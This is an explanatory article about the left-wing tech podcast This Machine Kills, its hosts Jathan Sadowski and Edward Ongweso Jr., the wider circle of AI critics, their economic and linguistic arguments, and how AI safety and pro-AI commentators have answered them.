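# This Machine Kills among left-wing critics of AI, and how its critics have answered

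## The podcast and the critics around it

This Machine Kills is a podcast about technology and capitalism. Its hosts are Jathan Sadowski, an academic at Monash University in Melbourne, and Edward Ongweso Jr., a journalist in Brooklyn. Jereme Brown produces it and makes the music. They describe it as a show about "technology and political economy" and as "Agitprop against innovation and capital". Political economy is the study of how ownership, money, labour and state power shape what gets built and who gains from it, so an episode on a new chatbot tends to spend much of its time on the investors behind it and the workers who have to deal with it.

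Sadowski and Ongweso belong to a loose circle of podcasters, writers and researchers who criticise the AI industry from the left, or are regularly grouped with those who do. The best known are Paris Marx, Ed Zitron, Emily Bender, Alex Hanna, Timnit Gebru and Brian Merchant. They have no common organisation or programme, but they share targets, chiefly the companies that build large language models. These are AI systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, trained on vast amounts of text, first to predict the next word and then usually to follow instructions and solve problems. The critics also attack AI hype, meaning claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence. They also quarrel with people in AI safety, the field of research and advocacy that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control, though many people in that field distrust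 the AI companies too.

### The show and its hosts

The fiftieth episode of This Machine Kills came out on 10 March 2021. The hosts released nearly two episodes a week for the next few years, and if they had kept that pace from the beginning, the show started in the second half of 2020. By 19 November 2026 they had reached episode 484, on the chipmaker Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

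About half of the podcast's episodes are free. In 2023 it released one free episode and one for paying subscribers on Patreon most weeks. The hosts explained a new structure at the start of episode 387, in December 2024, and since then free and paid episodes have mostly alternated, at about one a week, with 50 numbered episodes in 2025. Free episodes last between one and two hours, and the public can hear previews of four to eleven minutes from the paid ones. The hosts sometimes change the schedule. In May 2025 they ran two paid episodes in a row so that an interview with Bender and Hanna, who had written a new book, could be free the following week.

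Sadowski's own book is *The Mechanic and the Luddite*, from the University of California Press. The hosts launched it at the City Lights bookshop in San Francisco in early 2025, and a Melbourne launch followed that August. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. These critics use "Luddism" to mean judging a machine by whom it serves and resisting it where it harms workers, whereas the word usually suggests ineptitude with technology. It has become something of a shared label for the circle. In November 2025 the hosts returned from a New Luddism conference and a "Luddite Tribunal" in New York, and This Machine Kills advertised another tribunal at a Melbourne public library later that month.

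Ongweso comes from journalism. The guest biography for *Ghost in the Machine w/ Edward Ongweso Jr*, an episode of the podcast Turbulence, lists a staff job from 2019 to 2023 at Motherboard, the technology section of VICE News, and describes the work as mostly tech criticism, labour and financial reporting, and book reviews. Ongweso began a column for the American magazine The Nation in 2023, and a This Machine Kills episode that June covered the plans for it. *Edward Ongewso Jr*, an episode of the podcast Team Human, introduces Ongweso as a senior researcher at Security in Context. Ongweso has also written some fiction, including a cosmic horror story in the magazine Logic(s). Most of Ongweso's longer writing on AI now appears in a newsletter, The Tech Bubble, which began a series of essays on the "Silicon Valley Consensus" in early 2025.

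The two hosts discuss a batch of recent news stories, read one long document closely, or interview someone, usually about a new book or report. In April 2026 they spent a full episode on OpenAI's proposals for industrial policy, and over the next month they gave three episodes in a row to local opposition to data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. Much of the show has little to do with AI. The hosts are especially interested in insurance, and they have spent hours on catastrophe bonds, the middlemen of the American drug market, border surveillance and online gambling.

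This Machine Kills is openly left-wing. It advertised its March 2026 live show in San Francisco as "left-wing tech criticism". The sponsors were Bay Area Current, a local leftist publication, and the city's chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America.

### The neighbouring shows and institutes

Tech Won't Save Us is the podcast most similar to This Machine Kills. Paris Marx, a technology journalist, hosts the interview show and makes it with The Nation, which also runs Ongweso's column. It mainly covers the power of the big technology companies, with a strong focus on the environmental effects of their buildings and machines. In 2024 Marx made a four-part series for it, *Data Vampires*, about data centres. Marx also writes a newsletter, Disconnect, much of which is about how countries outside the United States might depend less on American technology firms.

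Ed Zitron hosts Better Offline, a show from Cool Zone Media, iHeart's podcast company. The show is about money, above all whether AI companies can ever earn back what they spend, and it focuses more on company accounts than the other shows described here. Zitron also writes long essays on the same subject in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At.

Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 takes its name from an American television comedy whose characters heckle bad films. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Hanna, a sociologist, heckle what they call hype artifacts, such as a company's press release, a research paper or a venture capitalist's book. They stream the recordings live on Twitch and finish with Fresh AI Hell, a quick review of the latest bad news. They call their method "ridicule as praxis", a phrase that also appears in the title of 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily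 Bender and Alex Hanna)*. Their book *The AI Con* came out in May 2025. By the spring of 2026 the podcast had reached its 76th episode, *There's No Ghost in the Machine (with Carmen Maria Machado)* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), a conversation about writers who hand their work to chatbots.

Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose staff are regular guests on the podcast. Reimagining, an interview podcast, introduces the computer scientist Timnit Gebru as the institute's founder. Gebru's exit from Google in December 2020, which made headlines around the world, was over a paper she wrote with Bender and others that called language models "stochastic parrots". DAIR studies harm that AI does now, often together with the low-paid workers who label AI training data. Hanna and a colleague, Sophie Song, have also been building a "Luddite Lab Resource Hub" there.

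Brian Merchant is a journalist whose newsletter, Blood in the Machine, covers AI mainly as a labour issue. He has also been journalist in residence at the AI Now Institute, where he wrote a report on how OpenAI and its rivals hoped to make money.

AI Now is a policy research institute whose co-directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, argue for tougher regulation of AI companies. Myers West previously advised the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, on AI. The co-directors' 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, included what they called a roadmap for action. In October 2026 the institute and the media organisation More Perfect Union held a People's AI Assembly in New York, and Sadowski and Ongweso devoted an episode to it.

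Data & Society is also a research institute, but it studies the social effects of data and automation more broadly. Its staff have written about fraud with generative AI, the Trump administration's industrial policy for AI and the construction of data centres in Pennsylvania. Both institutes supply the podcasts with guests who have read the legislation.

### Who has appeared on whose show

The table lists the exchanges that involve Sadowski, Ongweso or their show.

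| Date | Guest | Show |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Jathan Sadowski | Tech Won't Save Us |
| April 2025 | Edward Ongweso Jr. | Better Offline |
| 4 June 2025 | Emily Bender and Alex Hanna | This Machine Kills, episode 408 |
| 9 July 2025 | Alice Marwick, Data & Society | This Machine Kills, episode 413 |
| 22 July 2025 | Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, AI Now | This Machine Kills, episode 415 |
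| 6 August 2025 | Paris Marx and Brian Merchant | This Machine Kills, episode 417 |
| September 2025 | Edward Ongweso Jr. | Better Offline |
| 4 February 2026 | Brian Chen, Data & Society | This Machine Kills, episode 443 |
| May 2026 | Jathan Sadowski | Tech Won't Save Us |

Marx has wider links than anyone else in the circle. Marx has had Sadowski on twice and interviewed Bender in April 2023 and May 2025, and Gebru in 2024. Hanna features in *Data Vampires*. Zitron came on in March 2024 to talk about public anger at the technology industry, in the episode that became The Nation's *Silicon Valley Deserves Your Anger, With Ed Zitron* (2024). Marx has also been a guest on This Machine Kills and, in late 2024, on Bender and Hanna's show, for an episode on the environmental harm caused by data centres.

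Researchers from the same policy institutes appear on most of these podcasts. Within a few weeks in the summer of 2025, Myers West discussed the Trump administration's AI Action Plan with Sadowski and Ongweso, and she and her colleague Kate Brennan discussed it with Bender and Hanna. Marwick and Chen of Data & Society have appeared on This Machine Kills, and Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 has hosted three of their colleagues: Tamara Kneese, who directs the institute's climate work, and Maia Woluchem and Livia Garofalo, who research data centres.

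Ties between This Machine Kills and the linguists and computer scientists are harder to judge. Technical people appear on the show occasionally, generally with a book to discuss. The hosts rearranged their schedule to make their interview with Bender and Hanna free, but it was one stop on a book tour. *Media*, Bender's running list of press appearances, includes about twenty podcast interviews from May and June 2025 alone, on shows about subjects from virtual reality to university teaching. Three weeks before the Bender and Hanna interview, the hosts talked to another linguist, Hagen Blix, about *Why We Fear AI*, which he wrote with the computer scientist Ingeborg Glimmer. In February 2026 they interviewed the security technologist Bruce Schneier, who argues that AI can also strengthen democracy, a view Bender and Hanna had already spent an episode criticizing.

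Guest appearances between This Machine Kills and Bender and Hanna's show also seem to have gone only one way. Bender and Hanna's episode notes from about mid-2024 to May 2026 list neither Sadowski nor Ongweso as a guest. Their show began in 2022, so either could have appeared earlier, but no record of that has turned up.

No record has turned up of Zitron or Gebru as a guest on This Machine Kills. Neither appears in any episode between December 2024 and early June 2026, though there are several hundred older ones. Zitron's absence is a little surprising, since Ongweso went on Better Offline twice in 2025. The hosts have cited both critics, however. They linked Zitron's essay "Deep Impact" in the notes to a February 2025 episode on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and put "Monopoly Money", his essay on Google's monopoly, on the reading list for an August 2024 episode. In May 2023 they devoted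 a whole episode, without a guest, to TESCREAL, the acronym that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined for a cluster of Silicon Valley beliefs. They later removed the episode's paywall.

A link in the episode notes is weak evidence of a relationship, since the hosts also link to the Financial Times and read OpenAI's reports to criticize them. Repeated links are stronger evidence, and Merchant's newsletter appears in the notes to at least six episodes between February 2025 and January 2026, far more often than Zitron's. This fits with Merchant having been on the show.

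The circle is also looser than the exchanges in the table can make it look. This Machine Kills released 79 numbered episodes between early December 2024 and early June 2026, and 23 of them had guests. Only five of those featured anyone from the neighbouring shows and institutes described above. Some of the others, such as the interviews with Blix and Schneier, were close to the same subject, but most were with people who would not call themselves AI critics: the historian Quinn Slobodian on the far right's uses of biology, the political theorist Alyssa Battistoni on capitalism and nature, and Aaron Benanav (twice) on what might replace capitalism. Amazon employees explained how they were organising over the company's climate promises. Two members of the National Union of Healthcare Workers discussed their contract dispute with the hospital group Kaiser Permanente, which was partly about whether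 AI could replace therapists.

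## What the critics argue, and where they differ

The contract dispute at Kaiser is close to Sadowski and Ongweso's main concerns. They are more interested in what a hospital group's managers could do to staffing and pay once they owned a chatbot than in whether the chatbot can do a therapist's job.

### Ownership and labour

Sadowski explained the reasoning behind this to Justin Hendrix in *The Dangerous Combination of Technology and Capitalism* (2025). He argues that nobody can separate technology from capitalism, even in theory. He disagrees with the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, whose theory of surveillance capitalism he reads as a story about good companies that capitalism corrupted. If Sadowski is right, there was never a better Silicon Valley to go back to. In his account, companies have always paid for machines that help them get more value out of workers, and the ideal machine would produce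 value forever without any workers. He calls this the "perpetual value machine" and thinks the hope of building it drives AI investment much more than consumer demand does, though he also calls the quest quixotic. It follows that judging an AI system means asking who owns it and what they want it for.

The hosts of This Machine Kills added an argument about blame in episode 396, from March 2025. Their examples were police who rely on a facial recognition match instead of investigating, and bosses who use AI to monitor workers and threaten them with replacement. In both cases someone in authority uses the software to justify something harsh or lazy that they want to do, and the person affected has nobody to argue with. A year later the hosts applied the same idea to an Australian algorithm that decides how much home care old people get. The argument works even if the software is poor, because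 a wrong face match can still put someone in a cell.

People might also lose their jobs because of AI even if it does none of their work. When Amazon and Meta announced layoffs in late 2025, the hosts of This Machine Kills said the companies were cutting labour costs so that they could keep overspending on AI infrastructure.

Sadowski answers all this with Luddism. He says the original Luddites chose their targets carefully. When several owners kept machines in one factory, the Luddites smashed those belonging to owners notorious for low pay or dangerous work. They were skilled workers, and some of the machines were familiar, such as the gig mill, which had been used to finish cloth for more than a century. Sadowski concludes that we should first find out how a machine really works, which is the job of the mechanic in his book's title, and then whom it serves. If it does irreparable harm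 and nobody can feasibly redesign it, he thinks we should get rid of it.

Sadowski mostly argues for political solutions rather than physically breaking machines. He told Hendrix that the problems are now too large for machine-breaking. One of his examples is an office worker who refuses to use Microsoft Copilot and explains why. Another is the Federal Trade Commission, which made companies delete algorithms built on illegally acquired data when Lina Khan chaired it during the Biden administration. Sadowski thinks people should refuse AI tools now, because a tool is much harder to resist once it is standard practice.

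### The Silicon Valley Consensus

Ongweso's theory is about who finances AI. At Data & Society's event *One Year Later* in January 2026, Ongweso described a coalition of the biggest cloud computing companies, venture capitalists, fossil fuel firms and, increasingly, the American state. The September 2025 essay *The Silicon Valley Consensus & the "AI Economy"*, published in The Tech Bubble, also includes conservatives and reactionaries. Ongweso argues that these groups want different things and don't have to conspire. They agree only on building far more AI infrastructure than anyone needs and valuing it far too highly.

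On this theory, the members turn the paper wealth a boom creates into real wealth and then into political influence. They use that influence to win rules that make the next round easier and to weaken anyone who might stop them. It hardly matters what AI turns out to be able to do, as long as the boom lasts until the members can cash out or are so far ahead that they will profit from whatever comes next.

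Ongweso's main evidence is the gap between spending on AI and revenue from it, which was put at about $500 billion during the panel. Some of the support for this argument comes from people in finance. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, believes AI will transform the economy but, Ongweso said, sees no way to fill the gap. Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs had complained that nobody could name the trillion-dollar problem AI would solve. Ongweso also rejects the usual comparison with the early internet, because online shopping was a cheap replacement for something expensive from the first day, whereas AI needs huge spending up front.

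The theory also covers foreign policy. Ongweso compared the Trump administration's plans to oil exporters' practice of pricing oil in dollars. If other countries depended on American chips and cloud services and had to pay for them in dollars, AI could support American power in the same way. The Gulf monarchies would be useful partners because they have money to invest, cheap energy and little risk of protests against data centres.

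The theory explains how spending could continue despite a gap that worries even some believers, but it is hard to test. It fits both investors who cash out early and those who hold on for a lasting lead. Investors who sincerely expected AI to pay off would also build ahead of demand and lobby for favorable rules.

### Zitron's arithmetic

Zitron's case is easier to check because it is mostly numbers. He made it to Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment in *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (2025). It rests on the cost of inference, which means running a trained model to answer users. A software company normally spends heavily to create a product and then very little to serve each extra customer. Zitron argues that AI companies also lose money serving customers, so more customers can mean bigger losses.

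He used documents he had seen to put OpenAI's inference spending at $12.4 billion between the start of 2024 and September 2025, which he said was two or three times its revenue. The revenue figure was a minimum he calculated from the 20% share OpenAI pays to Microsoft. He also reported that Anthropic's Amazon cloud bills were about $2.6 billion in the first nine months of 2025, against roughly $2.5 billion of revenue. He admitted that he couldn't separate inference from training in those bills, which makes the Anthropic figure weaker evidence for his point.

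AI companies reply that models keep getting cheaper to run, but Zitron says that only the prices have fallen, because investors are subsidising users. He predicts a "subprime AI crisis" when the subsidies end, with costs rising sharply for the many startups that depend on OpenAI and Anthropic. He also rejects the idea that the AI companies' losses are normal for growing businesses. By his count, Amazon's cloud business burned about $68 billion in today's money over nine years and Uber about $33 billion, both less than the cost of OpenAI's infrastructure alone. He doubts that advertising can cover the losses, since the AI search company Perplexity made just $20,000 when it tried.

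Zitron has since become more certain. After OpenAI and Anthropic filed to go public in 2026, he wrote in *The Silicon Valley Bubble (Part 1)* that they had "no path to profitability" and that their backers were racing to find someone to sell to. *The Silicon Valley Bubble (Part 2)*, published in Where's Your Ed At, reported that OpenAI had spent $34 billion to make $13.07 billion. It also described Silicon Valley as a community that now mainly builds agreement about where money should go, which is very close to Ongweso's theory.

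### Parrots and the con

Bender and Hanna's criticism of AI starts from language. Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller set out the argument behind the phrase "stochastic parrots" in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), before the paper that made the phrase famous. They distinguish form, the marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, which they define as the link between those forms and something outside language, such as what a speaker is trying to get across. They argue that a model trained on text alone can't learn meaning, however much text it is given, because the data contains only forms.

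They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which words tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of them. Its small talk is convincing. Then the other islander reports being attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear, so it doesn't know what to suggest. The 2021 paper with Gebru and others applied the idea to large language models and added that people automatically look for a mind behind fluent words, so they supply the meaning themselves.

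Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained only on form, and allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its training also tied words to something else, such as pictures. That matters a good deal now that companies also train models on images and on whether the models' code runs. The octopus story also contains a testable prediction, that a system trained only on form will fail when it meets a really new problem.

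*The AI Con* presents this as a consumer warning. Bender and Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing term for a jumble of unrelated technologies. Software that transcribes speech has little in common with software that scores loan applicants or generates pictures, but because they share a label, the success of the first makes the others seem more credible. Words like "learn" and "hallucinate" add to the confusion by suggesting that the software has a mind. Employers and governments then buy text generators to do the work of teachers, nurses or journalists. In Bender and Hanna's view, the software can't do that work, so the remaining staff have to fix its mistakes, the public gets a worse service and the seller keeps the money. They expect AI to make many more jobs worse than it replaces.

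### Dependence on American companies

Marx worries that a few American companies control technology that everyone else has to use. Governments and businesses around the world rent computing power and software from these companies. Marx argues that this lets the companies, and the American government behind them, interfere with other countries' decisions. Canada offers some support for the argument, since it dropped a tax on large technology companies in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over the tax.

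Marx would rather countries build public alternatives than their own technology giants, which would have the same reasons as the existing ones to spy on users and fill the countryside with data centres. *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* (2024), which Marx wrote with the economist Cecilia Rikap and three other academics, proposes that non-profit international consortia provide computing infrastructure, and that new public institutions govern basic services such as search engines and AI models. Marx has since written *Hyperscale*, a book about data centres and the companies that own them.

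Marx also shares the circle's Luddism and discussed it with Sadowski in The Nation's *How to See Tech Like a Luddite* (2025). In Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, Marx calls the Luddite label a "badge of honor" and complains that people shut critics out of the conversation until it is too late to reverse the harm.

### Whether AI has to work badly

These critics all think that hype makes money for investors whether or not the promises come true, and that AI is already hurting people. They also think that companies and governments are choosing the direction AI takes and could choose another, which is why talk of inevitability annoys them so much. But if AI turned out to work well, it would affect their arguments very differently.

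If AI proved valuable, Marx's argument would get stronger, because depending on a foreign company for it would be more dangerous. Most of Sadowski's argument would get stronger too, because a machine that could replace workers would do more for its owners, and more damage to everyone else's bargaining power, than one that couldn't. Some of the harms the hosts discuss already depend on AI being good at something. In their This Machine Kills interview with Marwick, for example, they discussed how generative AI makes sophisticated scams cheap and easy to run on a large scale.

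Even so, the hosts often fall back on the claim that AI doesn't work. Sadowski suggests that a worker refusing Copilot say it makes the work worse, costs more and brings no return. That argument doesn't help someone whose boss has found a tool that does save time. This worker would need to argue about pay, workload or surveillance, where the Luddites' reasoning is more useful. The revenue gap Ongweso describes would also shrink if enough customers found AI worth the full price.

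Bateman asked Zitron whether someone could believe in the bubble and still think the technology was sound. Zitron said that the finances override everything else, which suggests that they could. But he criticized the technology as well as the finances. When Bateman described using ChatGPT to compare ways of filing a tax return, Zitron called it a better version of search and said nothing like that could justify the cost. He also said that the models weren't getting better and that "what we're seeing today is pretty much what they're always gonna be like". He was wrong about the models, and the mistake matters to his financial case because people will pay more for a model that can do more. A useful technology can still ruin its investors, but Zitron would have to show that revenue will never catch up with costs.

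Bender and Hanna's argument weakens the most as AI improves. They could still object to the label "AI", to the treatment of data workers and to companies taking writers' work without permission. But a con requires the buyer to get something other than what the seller promised, and the more jobs AI can do properly, the fewer buyers are being conned.

### Crash, regulation or refusal

Zitron predicts a crash more than he recommends one. Sadowski and Ongweso come closer to wanting one. After the layoffs at Amazon and Meta, they said on This Machine Kills that the cycle would go on until Silicon Valley felt the pain of its own mistakes. But a crash wouldn't settle who owns the data centres afterwards, and on Ongweso's theory some of the coalition will have sold out by then.

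Kak and Myers West of AI Now want governments to write and enforce much tougher rules. Sadowski's praise for Khan shows that he doesn't object to regulation as such, but he and Ongweso are wary of rules that restrict users and leave producers alone. In December 2025 they discussed two examples, Australia's ban on social media for under-16s and American laws that make people upload identification to watch pornography. They also think there are limits to what rules and unions can achieve. Benanav argued in his two interviews that earlier alternatives to capitalism failed because they changed the tools of the economy but kept the single goal of efficiency. A public AI company with the same aims as a private one would have the same problem.

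The hosts' guests don't all want the same thing either. In episode 417 Ongweso talked to Marx and Merchant about the rival AI plans of the United States, Europe and China, and about whose would win. The newsletters linked in the episode notes give an idea of each guest's concerns. Marx's included an attack on American "tech imperialism" and a case for public technology in Canada, while Merchant's were about Trump's AI plan and the industry's ambitions at home. A Canadian public alternative would do little for an American worker whose employer has bought a chatbot. And since Ongweso counts the state as part of the coalition behind the boom, public investment could just as easily keep the boom going as offer a way out of it.

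Schneier, the security technologist, is further from the hosts' position. He agrees that people with money and power use AI to get more of both, and he and the hosts discussed how that happens. But his hopes for democracy assume that AI is good enough to be worth having. On that view, it should be built differently, and refusing it would be a waste. He also disagrees with much of the left about tactics. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026), Schneier and Sanders accept that local opponents of data centres have legitimate concerns, but they worry that the fight distracts people from the companies' power. Sadowski and Ongweso see the data centres as one of the few places where ordinary people can challenge that power.

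### What they think of AI safety

The critics make two accusations against people who fear that advanced AI could kill everyone. One is that the fear is marketing. A company that says its product might end the world is also saying the product is extremely powerful, which helps its share price and makes today's harms look small. The other is that the fear is sincere but still helps the companies. The critics don't always distinguish the two, though evidence for one can be evidence against the other.

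*The AI Con* contains some of each. Bender and Hanna group "doomers" with "boosters" because both assume that enormously powerful machines are coming, and both draw attention away from what existing systems do. That complaint may be fair when applied to a chief executive, but it fits less well with Bernie Sanders, the left-wing American senator who was the subject of their May 2026 episode on extinction risk. Sanders opposes the AI companies and has nothing to sell, so if his fear helps them, he doesn't intend it to.

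Better Offline simply mocked AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than humans within a few years, with human extinction as one possible ending. Zitron, Ongweso and two other journalists discussed it in April 2025, and Cool Zone Media's *Radio Better Offline* bills it as "goofy" fan fiction that had gone viral in the tech industry. That label implies that its writers are fans, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they are cynics. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly.

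TESCREAL is the most developed version of the second accusation. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most involve using technology to overcome human limits. Effective altruism began as an attempt to do the most good with charitable money, and The Nation's *Silicon Valley's Quest to Build God and Control Humanity* describes how it turned into longtermism, which aims to give as many people as possible in the far future the best possible lives. As Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* notes, Gebru and Torres used this group of ideologies to explain why anyone is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do most things humans can.

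Gebru and Torres argue, roughly, that the seven movements overlap in their members, their funders and their picture of a glorious future. Anyone who believes in that future will think that almost nothing matters more than whether AGI goes well, and that present-day harms are small in comparison. Because AGI then looks like both the greatest hope and the greatest danger, believers naturally conclude that the right people had better build it first. So, on this account, the believers in safety end up founding and funding the companies in the race. Gebru and Torres also trace the ideas back to twentieth-century eugenics. Their argument doesn't depend on anyone lying, but it explains why people hold a belief without showing that the belief is false.

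Despite their TESCREAL episode, Sadowski and Ongweso have generally been more interested in what the believers' companies do than in whether the believers are sincere. "The Shinji Problem", from March 2026, is the clearest example. Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-minded AI company, had fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models, and many people admired it for standing firm. The hosts' wide reading for the episode included an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a long post about the contract terms on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with people in AI safety. They concluded in the show notes that the two sides differed over what AI could do "at this current moment" but had no basic disagreement about the ethics of putting it in weapons. They warned listeners not to mistake Amodei for a hero of the resistance. The following week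 they discussed a Washington Post report that the American military was using Anthropic's model, Claude, inside a Palantir system to generate and prioritise targets for missile strikes in Iran.

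## How AI safety and pro-AI commentators have answered

No direct reply to This Machine Kills has turned up in the news, or on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people in AI safety do much of their arguing. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an exhaustive newsletter on AI, doesn't seem to have discussed Ongweso either. However, a comment or passing remark would be easy to miss.

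Many of these commentators may never have heard the show, so their silence doesn't mean that they considered the hosts' arguments and found them weak. In 2026 This Machine Kills had 878 subscribers on Castbox, which suggests a modest audience, though Castbox is only one of many podcast apps. Many episodes are behind a paywall, and a long conversation is harder to search and quote than an essay. Sadowski's book is easier to quote, but the reviews its publisher, UC Press, displays include two from the left-wing publications Counterfire and Red Pepper and one from the LSE Review of Books. Red Pepper's *The Mechanic and the Luddite review* praised Sadowski for never making technology sound inescapable.

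Most of the published criticism is about Bender, Zitron or the left in general. The only known exchange with one of the show's hosts began with an essay that mentioned neither host.

### Newton and Ongweso

In December 2024, after a conference in Berkeley with many AI safety researchers, Casey Newton published *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* in Platformer, his newsletter about the technology industry. It divided AI's critics into two camps. People outside the industry, who post on social media and write newsletters, tended to think that "AI is fake and sucks". People who built or studied AI tended to think it was "real and dangerous", and Newton agreed with them.

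He pointed out that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users and that technology companies planned to spend $250 billion on AI infrastructure the following year. He admitted that investors sometimes misjudge a whole industry, but he took spending on that scale as a sign that they had already seen something real. He also kept a file of surprising uses of AI, such as detecting tuberculosis from the sound of a patient's voice.

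Newton's best argument was that the critics were "staring at the floor" of AI's abilities while its developers kept raising the ceiling. His main example was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had been publishing questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. GPT-2 was bad at arithmetic, and GPT-3 suggested absurd solutions to everyday problems, but GPT-4 answered Marcus's old questions correctly. Marcus told Newton that companies often train new models on the published examples, so the models still fail on slight variations. That is a reasonable worry about any single test, but critics who expect the failures to last are unlikely to plan for AI that has overcome them. Newton thought the main reason to be wary of the AI companies was that they might succeed.

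Ongweso replied within days with *The phony comforts of useful idiots* (2024), which called Newton's essay lazy and intellectually dishonest. Ongweso's main objection was that asking whether AI is "real" explains very little. The number of ChatGPT users doesn't show why people use it, or which workplaces are introducing it and for what purpose, and the size of an investment doesn't show what the money is buying. Ongweso thought a curious journalist would ask how a product fits into a company's business model, "or lack of one". Newton had also bundled very different technologies together as "AI", which made chatbots look better than they were. Ongweso argued that a framework built on the popularity of chatbots would probably overlook deepfakes, insurance technology and assassination drones.

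The point about users is a good one, because someone whose boss makes them use a chatbot is also a user. The complaint about harms is less fair. Newton had quoted Amazon's security chief, who said attempted attacks had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million in six or seven months, and had blamed generative AI for some of the danger. None of these objections addresses Newton's argument about the floor and the ceiling, since someone can read OpenAI's accounts carefully and still be wrong about what its models will do in two years.

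In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus objected that Newton had offered a false choice. He argued that a stupid AI can be dangerous, because people can use a system that ignores facts to make propaganda, or trust it to pick targets for weapons. Marcus said he did expect artificial general intelligence, just not soon and not from language models alone. He accepted Newton's practical conclusion, writing that if there was a 5% chance he was wrong about progress slowing down, governments should start preparing immediately.

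In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Dave Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, gave a clearer example of how bad technology does damage. ShotSpotter sells police departments a system for locating gunfire. Early coverage focused on what such powerful surveillance would do to privacy, but the bigger problem was that the system made too many mistakes. By the time an audit showed this, police had wasted a lot of time and money on it and harassed innocent people. Karpf recommended Ongweso's reply but thought Newton had a point about sceptics who kept finding new things AI couldn't do but never admitted how fast it was improving. He noted that AI's promoters had also made plenty of bad predictions, and he would be less forgiving of theirs because a billionaire's forecast can attract investment or stop a government from building a railway.

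In Disconnect, Marx pointed out that Newton, who was now telling readers that the sceptics were wrong this time, had said earlier in 2024 that he deeply regretted trying to keep an open mind about cryptocurrency. Marx also thought that accepting superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, as a real prospect pushes regulation in a direction the industry likes. This goes further than Ongweso's objections, and further than Marcus would. Marx called artificial general intelligence little more than a science fiction dream.

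Newton answered in Platformer's *What I learned from the "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, a post for paying subscribers. By other people's accounts, he conceded little. Karpf reported that Newton still thought his framing was fair. According to Marx, Newton said he knew about AI's drawbacks and had covered some of them, including deepfakes. He also criticised bloggers who studied AI companies' finances and missed the obvious, which Marcus, in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, took as a dig at Zitron. Marcus replied that progress had slowed since 2022, and that Google's newest model had only raised its score on one benchmark from 34.3 to 35.1. Newton had the stronger argument on that question, because models improved a great deal over the next two years and Marcus was wrong to expect a lasting slowdown.

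Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI in education and calls himself a sceptic, thought Newton had misunderstood who the sceptics were. Riley's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* sorts them into at least nine groups, by the programmer Simon Willison's (2024) count. Some are cognitive scientists who doubt that bigger language models will lead to general intelligence but are hopeful about other methods. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton like AI, want sensible regulation and think fears of extinction are overblown. A "DAIR wing", which includes Gebru and Bender, sees AI as the latest technology that powerful people use to oppress others. For almost every group, Riley asked whether its members thought AI was fake or sucked. He answered no each time except for the "neo-Luddite wing", which includes Zitron and Merchant, where he answered "Kind of". When he pressed Newton to name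 sceptics other than Marcus, Newton named only Zitron and the website Pivot to AI.

Riley linked to Ongweso's reply but didn't put either host of This Machine Kills in a group. They would fit the neo-Luddite wing by name and temperament. But their view that AI gives bosses and police more power is closer to the DAIR wing's, and is incompatible with thinking AI is inconsequential.

Newton's picture of the sceptics hasn't changed much since. In October 2026 he and the journalist Kevin Roose launched a podcast with NPR, and *Introducing Machine Gods* (Newton and Roose, 2026) calls their approach "AI realism". According to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), they place themselves between sceptics like Marcus and Bender, who think language models can't get anywhere near superintelligence, and accelerationists who want the government to spread AI as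 fast as possible. They also say they take seriously public worries about job losses and about data centres built with hardly any public consultation. Sadowski and Ongweso have been complaining about both for years, but they have no obvious place on a scale from doubt to enthusiasm, since someone could think AI will become extremely capable and object mainly to who will own it.

### "The left is missing out on AI"

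The argument picked up again in early 2026, when the newsletter Transformer published Dan Kagan-Kans's *The left is missing out on AI*. The article said that the left had convinced itself to hate, mock and ignore AI all at once. It quoted four left-wing magazines that described language models as machines for predicting, processing or rearranging words, and traced the idea to Bender. It also criticised Hanna, the novelist Cory Doctorow, the Atlantic writer Tyler Austin Harper and Will Menaker of the podcast Chapo Trap House. It didn't mention This Machine Kills, Sadowski, Ongweso or Zitron. One of the four magazines was The Nation, where Ongweso has a column, but the article didn't name the writer of the sentence it quoted from there.

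Kagan-Kans argued that "it just predicts the next word" describes how a model works but reveals little about what it can do. Carbon dioxide warms the planet by absorbing infrared radiation, though its 0.04% share of the atmosphere sounds far too small to do so. Similarly, learning to predict words across millions of different texts may force a model to build some representation of the world. The description is also out of date, since companies now train models to give answers that people prefer and to work through problems step by step.

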